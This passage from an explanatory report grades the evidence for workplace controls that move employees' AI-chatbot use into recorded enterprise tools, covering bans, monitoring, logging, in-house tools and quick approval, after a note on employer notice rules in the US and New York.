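American employers usually have more freedom, though some states require notice. New York, for example, requires private employers that monitor electronic communications to tell new staff in writing. A multinational bank may have to base a single logging policy on the country with the strictest rules, or use different settings in different offices.

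### How strong is the evidence for each control?

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether any of these controls moves work from personal accounts into recorded tools. The table ranks them by the best evidence available, starting with controls for which researchers have measured something similar.

| Control | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Providing, teaching and encouraging an enterprise tool | Humlum and Vestergaard: chatbot use was 93% with all three and 41% with none | Measured, but as a correlation and for all use, not unapproved use |
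| Banning AI | Humlum and Vestergaard: use was about a third of the usual rate where employers prohibited it | Measured, but as a correlation from late 2024 |
| Asking staff to confirm before they open an unapproved site | Glassman and colleagues: this worked better than blocking or quotas | Measured for personal browsing, not AI |
| Monitoring with a threat of punishment | Jiang and colleagues: the effect of the threat disappeared within four months | Measured for personal browsing, not AI |
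| Replacing a restriction with an in-house tool | JPMorgan, Walmart and Samsung all did this | Company reports, with no figures on unapproved use |
| Automatic logs and exports | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI document what their products record | Company reports of how the products work |
| Blocking sites, checking outgoing data and gateways | Providers describe the controls | Company reports of how the products work |
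| Pilots and quick approval | Debevoise recommends pilots | Advice only |
| Amnesties, open use by managers and penalties only for serious harm | Reasoning from the messaging cases and surveys | Advice only |

A control placed low in the table is untested and may still work. Quick approval costs little and is easy to reverse, so a firm could reasonably try it before anyone has studied it. Reading employees' prompts is riskier, because staff who have moved to personal accounts may not come back when the policy changes.
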